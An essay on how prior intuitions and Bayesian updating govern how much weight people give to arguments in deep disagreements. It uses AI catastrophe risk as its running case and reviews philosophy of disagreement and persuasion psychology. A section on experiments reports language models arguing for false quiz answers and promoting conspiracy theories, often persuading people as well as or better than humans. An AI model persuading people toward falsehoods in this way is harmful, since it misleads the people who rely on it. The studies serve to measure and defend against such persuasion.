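# How Prior Intuitions Shape the Weight Given to Arguments in Deep Disagreements

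## What intuitions, priors and deep disagreements are

People who understand the same argument and find no mistake in it often still disagree about its conclusion. Their views depend in large part on what they thought likely beforehand. Philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief discuss such cases as disagreements, and statisticians describe them using prior probabilities.

The dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity is a clear case. Two well-informed people might read the same essay arguing that companies will build systems more capable than any person, that nobody knows how to give such systems reliably safe goals, and that a very capable system with the wrong goals would take control away from humans. Neither reader can name a false premise or an invalid step. One finishes alarmed, while the other finds the essay interesting but still thinks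 catastrophe is very unlikely.

In a similar published exchange, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog treated the number of controversial steps in the AI catastrophe scenario as a reason for scepticism. The reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, grants that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but holds that he had not guarded well enough against the errors that come with it. Both writers consider the same steps but differ over how much doubt those steps should leave.

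### Intuitions and priors

An argument is a set of premises that someone offers in support of a conclusion. An intuition is a judgement that something is true or likely, that a person holds without inferring it from a stated argument. Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state this is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) groups their accounts. Some equate an intuition with a belief, or with a belief that the person did not consciously infer. Others equate it with a disposition to believe. Still others hold that it is a distinct conscious state in which a proposition seems true, whether or not the person believes it.

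There is a good case for the last view. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, a person may work out which of the plausible statements in a paradox is false and find that it still seems true. An intuition can therefore persist after a person changes their mind. For example, someone may reason their way to the view that AI catastrophe is fairly likely, and say so sincerely, but find that the prospect still feels far-fetched.

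The encyclopedia focuses on philosophical intuitions, such as the judgement that a square cannot have five sides, rather than the hunches of experienced practitioners, such as a nurse who sees at once that an infant has sepsis or a firefighter who senses which way a fire will go. Intuitions about AI risk seem more like these hunches because they concern what will happen in the world. However, nobody has watched dozens of societies build advanced AI the way a nurse has watched dozens of infants.

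A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering a particular argument or piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. If a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% before reading an essay and 6% after, her prior is 2% and her posterior is 6%. Both terms are relative to a particular step in her thinking, so the 6% becomes her prior when she opens the next essay.

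Intuitions and priors are easily confused. An intuition is a felt judgement. A prior is a number that may represent an intuition, but it may also come from somewhere else, as when an insurer takes the chance of a house fire from past claims. An intuition also doesn't correspond to an exact number. Someone who says "That seems very unlikely" might mean one chance in fifty or one in a million, and two people with much the same feeling could write down very different numbers.

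An intuition can affect how a reader weighs an argument at three points. One is the reader's starting probability. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and another puts it at one in three, both may decide that an essay makes catastrophe twice as likely. The first person then puts it at one in five hundred and still thinks it improbable, while the second puts it at two in three.

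Intuition also affects how strong the argument seems. Someone who expects complicated projects to go wrong will need little support for the premise that engineers will fail to make powerful AI systems safe in time, because it seems close to common sense. A reader who expects engineers to fix problems as they appear will see the same premise as a bold prediction and look hard for evidence. The two would rate the argument differently even if asked to ignore its conclusion.

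A default is the view a person returns to when the arguments against it fail. Suppose a critic refutes the essay. A reader who worried about AI only because of the essay goes back to her default, which is that catastrophe is unlikely. A reader to whom catastrophe always seemed likely loses one way of explaining his view, but he may keep the view. He would need a convincing reassuring argument to stop worrying, and if that argument later failed, he would go back to worrying.

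### Fogelin's account of deep disagreement

Two people may differ over what counts as a reason, as well as over a starting probability. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, built his account of such disagreements on a description of arguments that work. A man explains his route through town by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion replies that the ice cream should come last because it will melt. The exchange can succeed because both know the local roads and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream, though neither mentions these things.

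Fogelin called an exchange "normal" when the parties broadly share beliefs and preferences of this sort, as well as procedures for settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples can look in the record book. They would find it bizarre if someone asked why anyone should trust record books at all. Even insults depend on this shared background, since calling a man pig-headed accuses him of resisting reasons whose force he would recognise in another setting.

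Fogelin claimed that argument cannot work without a shared background, which is a stronger claim than that the dispute never ends. People still use words like "proof" and "reason", but in doing so they appeal to common ground they do not have. On his account, a deep disagreement comes from a clash of framework propositions, the underlying principles within which each side reasons. Heat and stubbornness do not make a disagreement deep, and the parties to a deep disagreement may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. The signs of a deep disagreement are that it persists after each side has answered the ordinary criticisms, and that agreement on the facts does not end it.

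Fogelin's main example was affirmative action quotas. Opponents argue that quotas help some people who never suffered from prejudice, miss others who did, and burden individuals who never gained from past discrimination. Defenders can accept all this and reply that prejudice struck people as members of a group, so the injured group now has a claim against the group that injured it. Opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while defenders assume that groups can have them too. Fogelin admitted that he saw no way to settle which side was right. He added in a note that, in his experience, everyone felt some force in the argument from individual rights, but many felt little in the argument from group rights. This is one teacher's impression, but it is a fair illustration of how a background commitment affects how strong an argument seems.

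Fogelin considered whether people could settle deep disagreements by stating their hidden principles and arguing about those, but he thought this would disappoint. He found that a sentence like "the fetus is a person" belongs to a whole system of propositions, models and habits of thought that support one another, so nobody can test one sentence alone. He took the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which compares certain propositions to hinges because they must stay fixed for us to doubt other things. Fogelin concluded that no rational procedure resolves such disputes and that persuasion takes over where reasons stop. He did not think such disputes were common, and observed that a man whose religious views strike his neighbours as mad may still give sound advice on short-term lease options.

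### Whether argument can settle a deep disagreement

Lugg (1986) replied to Fogelin within a year, in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, that there was no cause for alarm. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, developed two of Lugg's points into the main reply to Fogelin.

For Feldman, a disagreement has a rational resolution if there is some way of presenting the arguments and evidence to which the rational response is to stop disagreeing. Whether the people involved would actually come to agree doesn't settle this, because obstinate people miss good resolutions and gullible people accept bad ones. People can also stop disagreeing without either side winning, because both can suspend judgement.

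Suppose two friends disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1955, and two equally trustworthy encyclopedias give different answers. Until they find a reason to distrust one of the books, both friends should suspend judgement. Neither can justify giving one book more weight because he read it first, since the order in which he read them has no bearing on who won. The same reasoning counts against favouring a view merely because one started with it.

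Feldman argued that framework propositions can be assessed in the same way as other propositions. People can trace the consequences of "groups have moral standing", compare it with similar claims and weigh objections, and some do change their minds about it. On his view, a person's total evidence supports the proposition, counts against it or is neutral, and the appropriate attitude is belief, disbelief or suspended judgment, respectively.

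He then considered three replies a defender of Fogelin might give. The first is that each side has evidence it has not managed to share. But each side can report having such evidence, and the report carries much the same force as the evidence itself. The second is that the same evidence permits more than one reasonable response, depending on one's framework. The parties can then discuss what supports what, and if they come to see both responses as acceptable, it is hard to say what either still denies in the other's position. The third is that framework propositions cannot be rationally assessed. In that case nobody has grounds for thinking his own framework is correct, and suspending judgement again looks right.

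Feldman accepted one drawback of this reply, that the disagreement can end while the issue stays open. Henderson (2020) objected that this is a superficial notion of resolution and that Fogelin had a more substantive one in mind. She also pointed to another reading of Fogelin, on which his central concern is the role of common ground in arguing. Wright distinguished Fogelin's modest claim, that argument cannot settle some disagreements, from his radical claim, that nothing rational can. Feldman's case is strong against the radical claim but weaker against the modest one, because two people who have both suspended judgement on quotas have still not learned whether quotas are fair.

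It is also harder to picture someone suspending judgement about a probability than between "yes" and "no". Someone who must say how likely an AI catastrophe is has to name a figure or a range, and no figure is neutral, since even 50% would be an alarming forecast. Feldman allowed that people with degrees of belief can resolve their disagreement by coming to hold the same degree, but people with different priors disagree about which degree that should be.

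Disagreements about matters of fact can be deep too, although Fogelin's cases were moral. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement* gives the example of a Young Earth creationist, who treats the Bible as the most reliable basis for general beliefs about humankind and the cosmos. When he and a geologist disagree about the age of the Earth, each questions both the other's date and the world-view that makes sense of it. Lynch (2009), in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*, traced disputes like this to circularity. Both sides want true beliefs, but each can defend its basic method only by relying on that method, and they share no higher principle that could settle the dispute.

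Lynch later proposed a practical way around the impasse, the "Method Game", which Lagewaard (2021) describes in *Agnostic Response to Deep Disagreement*. Lynch modelled it on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Players look for principles about how to form beliefs that every reasonable person could commit to. If they succeed, a creationist and a geologist would have common rules for making policy, though they might still disagree about the Earth's age. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, is more hopeful about reason itself and discusses cases, mostly Wittgenstein's own, in which he finds that reason helps resolve deep disagreements. Almagro (2024), in *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, argues that most political argument is unproductive because of what he calls deep conflict,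 rather than deep disagreement.

*Rationally irresolvable disagreement* lists authors who assume that deep disagreements resist rational resolution and others who reject the link. *Folk and theoretical concepts of deep disagreements* warns that there are now so many competing definitions that scholars may be talking past one another. It is therefore safer to use a definition that leaves open whether argument can resolve these disagreements. A deep disagreement is a dispute in which the parties differ over both the conclusion and the background commitments by which they judge arguments.

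### Disagreement between peers

Much of the philosophical writing on disagreement deals with shallower cases, such as two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45. They agree about arithmetic, but one of them has made a mistake. Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* calls two people "epistemic peers" on a question when they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

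Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, thought that a person who disagrees with someone else, and has no more reason to suspect the other of error than himself, must become neutral on the question. Similar views are now called conciliatory. Kelly defends the opposite, steadfast view that a peer's disagreement does not by itself make it irrational for someone who has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments to keep their belief.

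In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing if they start from the same priors, update their beliefs by the rules of probability and have common knowledge of one another's opinions. Kelly replies that this result depends on the shared priors. Assuming them means assuming that the parties already agree on what any possible piece of evidence would mean, and real disputants often do not. His own definition of a peer mentions evidence and intellectual virtues but not priors, so the two readers of the AI essay could be peers by that definition and still start from very different probabilities.

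Deep disagreement makes it harder to say who counts as a peer. Barker, in *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement*, treats disagreement between peers who follow conflicting norms about what to believe as a distinct problem. *Disagreement, Certainties, Relativism*, a study of Wittgenstein, concludes that many clashes over basic certainties force each side to stop regarding the other as a peer, because sharing those certainties is part of being a peer. Someone who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, is no longer a credible judge of arithmetic. People who differ about AI risk can seldom dismiss each other so easily, and we would have to study them to find out whether their dispute is deep in Fogelin's sense or one between peers with very different priors.

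Kelly separates descriptive from normative questions about disagreement, and the same division applies to arguments that run against intuition. The descriptive question is how people weigh an argument against what already seemed likely to them, and the normative question is how they should. An experiment might show that readers rate arguments lower when they find the conclusions implausible, but it would not settle whether they were wrong to do so. Kelly adds that the normative question would matter even if people could not change their habits, because they would learn from the answer whether to be proud of those habits or somewhat embarrassed by them.

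## How much a persuasive argument should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the usual answer to how far a person ought to move. It is simplest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 30% is odds of 30 to 70. The rule is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

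The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two readers agree that an essay on AI catastrophe deserves a ratio of 5, so each multiplies their prior odds by 5. The reader who started at 1% moves from odds of 1:99 to 5:99, or about 4.8%. The reader who started at 30% moves from 30:70 to 150:70, or about 68%. Neither has made a mistake, but they were 29 percentage points apart before the essay and are about 63 points apart after it.

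| Prior | Ratio of 1.125 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 18.2% | 35.7% | 69.0% |
| 30% | 32.5% | 46.2% | 68.2% | 89.6% |

The rule multiplies odds, not probabilities. The difference is negligible when the probability is small, but a ratio of 2 raises a probability of one in three to one in two, not to two in three.

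The rule also shows how much evidence each reader would need. To reach a 50% probability of catastrophe, the reader who starts at 30% needs a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, while the reader who starts at 1% needs a ratio of 99. If the second reader says that a good essay is not enough to convince her, she may be applying the rule correctly.

### What a listener learns from a persuasive argument

It is harder to say where a ratio like 5 comes from. When a thermometer reads 39 degrees, the evidence is the reading, and doctors know roughly how often healthy people get that result. With an argument, the evidence is that an advocate put together a persuasive case and the listener saw no flaw in it. The weight of that evidence depends on how often this happens when the claim is false.

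Suppose a skilled advocate can produce a persuasive case for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, so hearing a persuasive case raises a prior of 1% to about 1.1%. For the ratio to reach 5, the advocate's success rate with false claims would have to fall to 18%.

A listener should change their belief more when a brilliant advocate argues badly than when he argues well. The advocate fails to make a good case for 10% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a poor case from him halves the odds that the claim is true.

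The ratio also depends on the listener. A structural engineer would spot a mistake in most false articles claiming that a bridge is about to collapse, while a reader with no training would usually miss it. If neither finds anything wrong with such an article, it is strong evidence for the engineer but only weak evidence for the untrained reader.

An argument can give people reason to change a belief without adding any new observation of the world, because they have not worked out every consequence of what they already believe. The standard theory of probability describes a reasoner who has, and who could therefore learn from the facts in an essay but never from its logic. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly more than half. Many people guess far lower, although they know how many days there are in a year and could do the multiplication. Seeing the calculation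 raises their estimate, even though they learn nothing new about the people in the group.

An argument can also show someone that her probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose a reader gives 90% to each of two premises and 5% to a conclusion that follows from them. Each premise has a 10% chance of being false, so the chance that both are true is at least 80%, and the conclusion must be at least that likely. She has to change at least one of these probabilities, but logic does not determine which. She might lower a premise instead of raising the conclusion, especially if she suspects a flaw she has not found.

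### Why several arguments may count as one

The likelihood ratios of independent arguments multiply. Three such arguments, each with a ratio of 5, have a joint ratio of 125, which raises a prior of 1% to about 56%. One of them alone would raise it to 4.8%.

However, arguments about the same topic are seldom independent. One essay might describe an AI system that seizes a power grid, another a system that manipulates an election, and a third a system that copies itself across the internet. All three might depend on the assumption that capable systems will pursue long-range goals of their own. If that assumption is false, all three arguments fail. A reader who has already taken it into account when judging the first essay should let the other two change their belief only by as much as their new content justifies, which may be very little.

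Further arguments from the same source also add little evidence. An advocate who can write one persuasive case for a false claim can probably write ten. Once the first has appeared, the rest are almost as likely to follow if the claim is false as if it is true, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. The same goes for an argument that a reader hears from five friends who all read the same blog.

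### Epistemic learned helplessness

In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander explained why he had concluded from experience that his own ratio was about 1 in some subjects. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which proposes a radically different history of the ancient Near East, and found it so obviously right that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously right that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him just as thoroughly, and the same thing happened for several more rounds.

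Reading other cranks stopped him from being swayed by Velikovsky. Several were nearly as gifted, and all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another: the story of Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a lost Ice Age civilisation. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone now gives him a good argument about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

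Alexander calls this habit epistemic learned helplessness, and in an aside he defends it as correct Bayesian practice. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his prior. His reading of the cranks gives him a rough estimate of the most important number, which is how often false theories sound convincing to him. Many incompatible theories all did, and nearly all of them must be false, so the number must be high. If it is 90%, then finding a theory convincing should multiply his odds that it is true by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, even if true theories always convince him.

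He thinks most people are right to behave this way most of the time, because otherwise almost any fluent speaker could talk them into anything. Clever people do it too. He has never heard a coherent refutation of the argument that we live in a computer simulation, yet he has never met anyone who fully accepts the argument and lives accordingly. Doctors who ignore exciting new studies protect themselves in a similar way, since a large share of such studies turn out to be wrong.

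The defence is sound when its premise holds, but it justifies less than it may seem to. Alexander limits his helplessness to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and he trusts his reasoning in most others. A ratio of 1 also leaves a person at their prior, which is different from refusing to admit the slightest possibility of being wrong. For ancient history, he could take that prior from the archaeologists, who largely agree, but on AI catastrophe a reader would first have to choose which experts to take it from.

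### How arguments reach people

A persuasive case is weaker evidence when many people have been looking for one. Suppose a writer who searches for a persuasive case has a 30% chance of finding one if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A case from a single writer then has a likelihood ratio of 3. When fifty writers search separately and readers pass around only the best result, at least one writer is practically certain to succeed if the claim is true, but the chance is still 99.5% if it is false. The ratio falls to about 1.005, even though readers might see exactly the same essay.

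A reader who knew how many of the fifty had succeeded could judge the claim much better, because about fifteen would succeed if it were true and about five if it were false. But failed searches are rarely published, so the reader usually sees one excellent essay and doesn't know how many people tried to write it.

The audience also goes through a selection process, which Philip Trammell described in a blog post that the LessWrong user Noosphere89 quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025). People meet an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, and hear a first round of arguments. How compelling these seem depends on their true strength plus some random error. Those who are unimpressed leave, and the rest raise their remaining objections and hear a second round, and so on.

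If a thousand people start hearing a case made over five rounds, and four in five listeners accept the arguments in each round and stay for the next, about 410 people reach the final round and about 328 end up as believers. So 80% of those who hear the whole case accept it, but only about a third of the original thousand do. Believers can truthfully say that most people who heard the whole case agree with them, and that each of the 672 sceptics left over an objection that most people who heard the reply to it thought mistaken. This can happen whether or not the claim is true. Trammell thought that if people chosen at random had to hear all the arguments, most would remain unpersuaded.

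In a comment on the post, Raemon replied that critics had not simply stopped taking part in the debate. He was reluctant at first to accept the arguments for AI risk, because they were complicated and he could imagine clever arguments convincing him of something false. He moved toward accepting them over about four years, partly because the published replies he read seemed to him to miss the main points.

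Raemon's reasoning is valid in form. Suppose able critics would find a strong rebuttal 60% of the time when an argument is wrong and 20% of the time when it is right. Their failure to find one is then twice as likely if the argument is right (80%) as if it is wrong (40%). But this holds only if able critics actually tried. Noosphere89 accepted that poor rebuttals are some evidence, but replied that selection is so strong, and so hard to remove, that one can still learn only a limited amount from arguments. 1a3orn added that a movement with some bad early arguments may meet fewer objections to its later ones, because the people who would have objected have already left. Raemon wrote that he has since seen critics who address most of the real points, though they have not persuaded him that the risk is small.

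### The cost of ignoring persuasive arguments

A person who ignores every persuasive argument for a strange conclusion will miss the ones that are true. Alexander accepts this, noting that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. He ends the Slate Star Codex essay by saying he is glad that some people never become helpless. They are more likely to fall for bad ideas, but he thinks only they can discover that something basic is wrong and make others willing to consider it.

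One of his readers, a law student, gave an example that seems to support stubbornness but also shows its risk. In *Buck v. Bell* the United States Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law. The student found that almost everyone involved had very convincing arguments for such laws, and that the only justice to dissent was Pierce Butler, whom the student thought wrong about nearly everything else. Butler wrote no opinion, so nobody knows why he dissented. But in a place where sterilisation laws had become normal, someone who rejected every unfamiliar conclusion would also have rejected the case for repealing them.

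A rule of ignoring persuasive arguments keeps people wherever they started, so it doesn't favour sceptics about AI. Someone whose first impression was a 30% chance of catastrophe would have to ignore reassuring arguments just as firmly as someone who started at 1% would have to ignore alarming ones, and their estimates would never get any closer.

Selection also affects which arguments sceptics encounter. A company that sells AI has reason to look for reassuring arguments, just as an organisation that raises money to prevent catastrophe has reason to look for alarming ones. A reader who gives up after one bad article about AI risk may never see the best case for taking the risk seriously, and his friends may mostly share the articles that are easiest to mock. After a few years, he too will find that the people he respects have heard the arguments and agree with him.

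So selection is a reason to bring the ratio closer to 1 for persuasive arguments on either side, but not a reason for anyone to lower their probability of catastrophe below what it was before they heard any arguments.

### Experiments on persuasion by AI

Until recently, it took a rare talent like Velikovsky's to make a false theory sound very convincing. Experiments with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, suggest that a persuasive case is now easy to produce. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, OpenAI's model, and the researchers assigned the sides at random. Some opponents also received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political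 affiliation of the person they faced.

Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time. Without the facts, it had no statistically significant advantage, and human debaters gained no detectable advantage from having them. GPT-4's advantage was also not significant on the topics people had the strongest opinions about. The human opponents were paid online workers with a few minutes for each stage, which makes them a fairly weak comparison.

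*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 15 minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

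The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters, 5.9 points further than the canvassers, and 8.2 points further than the ordinary workers. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI average.

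The debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved only slightly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the restricted version made about 12.

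The effect extended to small sums of real money. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

These changes mostly did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. But how much weight an argument deserves depends on whether people are as easily persuaded of a false conclusion as of a true one. A study of policy opinions cannot test this, because the proposals have no agreed right answer.

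Worryingly, though, across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

### Persuasion towards true and false claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared the effects of AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. The researchers fact-checked the theories and rated 91% of them false. In an experiment with 814 people and the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The two changes did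 not differ significantly in size.

When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it reduced belief by 11.0 points, nearly as much as before, but raised it by only 4.6. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it. Three other leading models promoted the theories successfully. A reader who knows that a system sticks to accurate claims therefore has some reason to trust its persuasiveness more. This is not a complete safeguard, because the AI restricted to truthful arguments still raised belief a little by choosing facts that seemed to support the theories.

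Quiz questions allow a more direct estimate of the likelihood ratio, because the answers are known. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers while a persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers agreed with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a ratio of 1.9.

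That figure includes people who would have given the same answer anyway, since quiz takers working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Looking only at changes roughly corrects for this. Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points out of a possible 29.8, and its deceptive arguments lowered it by 15.1 out of a possible 70.2. So Claude won over about 41% of the people who would have been wrong when it argued honestly, and about 22% of those who would have been right when it argued deceptively. The ratio is again about 1.9.

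Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided the difficulty by having the persuader argue against the participant's first answer in the conversations they used for their main tests. The questions were about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. When people had been unsure of their answer, the AI changed their minds 76% of the time if it was right and 82% of the time if it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Being right made more difference when people had been confident. In that experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while the AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time.

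| Study | Persuader and listeners | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all quiz takers | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | People, all quiz takers | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-4.5, unsure listeners | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-5, confident listeners | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
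| Jones and colleagues | People, confident listeners | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |

These ratios are small. At a ratio of 1.2, being persuaded raises a 1% prior to 1.2% and a 30% prior to 34%. At 2.4, the highest ratio in the table, the same priors rise to 2.4% and 51%. The ratios are lower for AI persuaders than for people in both studies, although Jones and colleagues could not rule out chance as the explanation for the difference in their study.

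Confident listeners probably did better because they already knew something about the subject, which made false arguments harder to accept. That would fit Alexander's experience of being helpless about ancient history but not about most other subjects. None of this supports exact figures for AI risk, however, because the questions were short, the persuaders were told to defend whichever answer they were given, and someone who has thought about a problem for years is in a different position from a student with a few minutes to discuss a physics puzzle.

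### What "I was persuaded" is worth

A person can learn how far to trust an advocate by finding out when the advocate was right. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. An AI that had been right four times in a row persuaded them 95% of the time in the fifth conversation, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong four times. In a second experiment, participants never saw the correct answers, and the rates were 90% and 89%. Nobody can look up whether advanced AI causes a catastrophe, so readers of arguments about it are in much the same position as participants in the second experiment.

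Self-reports about AI-risk arguments are not very reassuring either. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans. Respondents estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one short argument, and then estimated it again. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, though it raised their probabilities the third least.

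In the first version of the poll, each argument was listed with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their probability while 7 raised it. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their probability, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. The organisers called the poll small and scrappy, and some of the movement must be noise, because it is hard to pick the same number twice on a slider. But if respondents could not tell a real argument from one about music, their ratings of how compelling it was carry very little information.

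The content of an argument can still be useful evidence. A reader can check its facts, look for an assumption that several arguments share, and find out whether able critics have tried to answer it. Each of these checks can produce a likelihood ratio well above or below 1. The feeling of having been persuaded is much weaker evidence by itself, particularly when the reader knows little about the subject and the advocate could have argued either side.

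A reader who finds a chatbot's case for AI catastrophe convincing can test how much it should change her belief by asking the chatbot for the best case against. If the second case convinces her just as much, she has learned little from being convinced by the first, and she should return to her prior belief and check the claims in both.

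## How prior belief changes how strong an argument seems

So far, the two readers of the AI essay have agreed on how strong it was and differed only in their prior beliefs. Real readers often disagree about the strength too, partly because of what psychologists call biased assimilation. People accept evidence that fits their views at face value and look hard for faults in evidence that doesn't.

### The capital punishment experiment

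The best-known demonstration comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One method followed murder rates over time, and the other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, with and without the death penalty. The researchers swapped the methods between the two studies, so that each method provided evidence for deterrence for some students and evidence against it for others.

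For each study, the students first saw a card with the result, then a fuller account with criticisms and replies. They rated how convincing the study was from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that favoured deterrence an average of 1.4 and the other study −1.8. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and 0.1. Because both methods appeared on both sides, a difference in the studies' quality can't easily explain these ratings.

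Both groups read the same mixed evidence. Afterwards, supporters of capital punishment said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to it, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

Ratings from the middle of the experiment suggest that the students' prior views mattered most when they examined the methods and could find reasons to reject an unwelcome result. Right after seeing the result that favoured deterrence, opponents reported moving 0.4 points towards supporting the death penalty. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported moving 0.9 points away from it. Supporters reversed in the same way over the study they disliked.

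*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports the same pattern with arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Participants argued against the opposing side's arguments and accepted their own side's without criticism. A reader can check every objection carefully and honestly and still reach a biased verdict because she looked for objections to only one of the two arguments.

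Scientific training doesn't remove the effect. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) reports an experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and a survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups judged research reports to be better when the reports agreed with their beliefs. Among the graduate students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

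### Whether mixed evidence drives people apart

Lord and colleagues' second claim, about how students' views changed, has held up much less well than their first. They measured the change by asking students how much their views had changed, and people are poor judges of that. They also had no comparison group that read something else.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the original design online with 118 people and found almost the same ratings of the evidence. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that supported their view 4.1 points more convincing than the other, while opponents rated the other study 2.2 points more convincing. The two groups again reported changes that moved their views further apart.

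But these 118 people were part of a larger experiment, in which the researchers randomly assigned 686 participants to read different mixtures of favourable and unfavourable studies. They could then compare the groups' beliefs without relying on participants' own accounts of how their views had changed. According to the corrected figures in the *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, the only clear change was among supporters of capital punishment, who moved towards the evidence they disliked. Each unfavourable study lowered their support by about 0.33 points on a seven-point scale. The other three effects were also in the direction of the evidence, but they were close to zero and not statistically significant.

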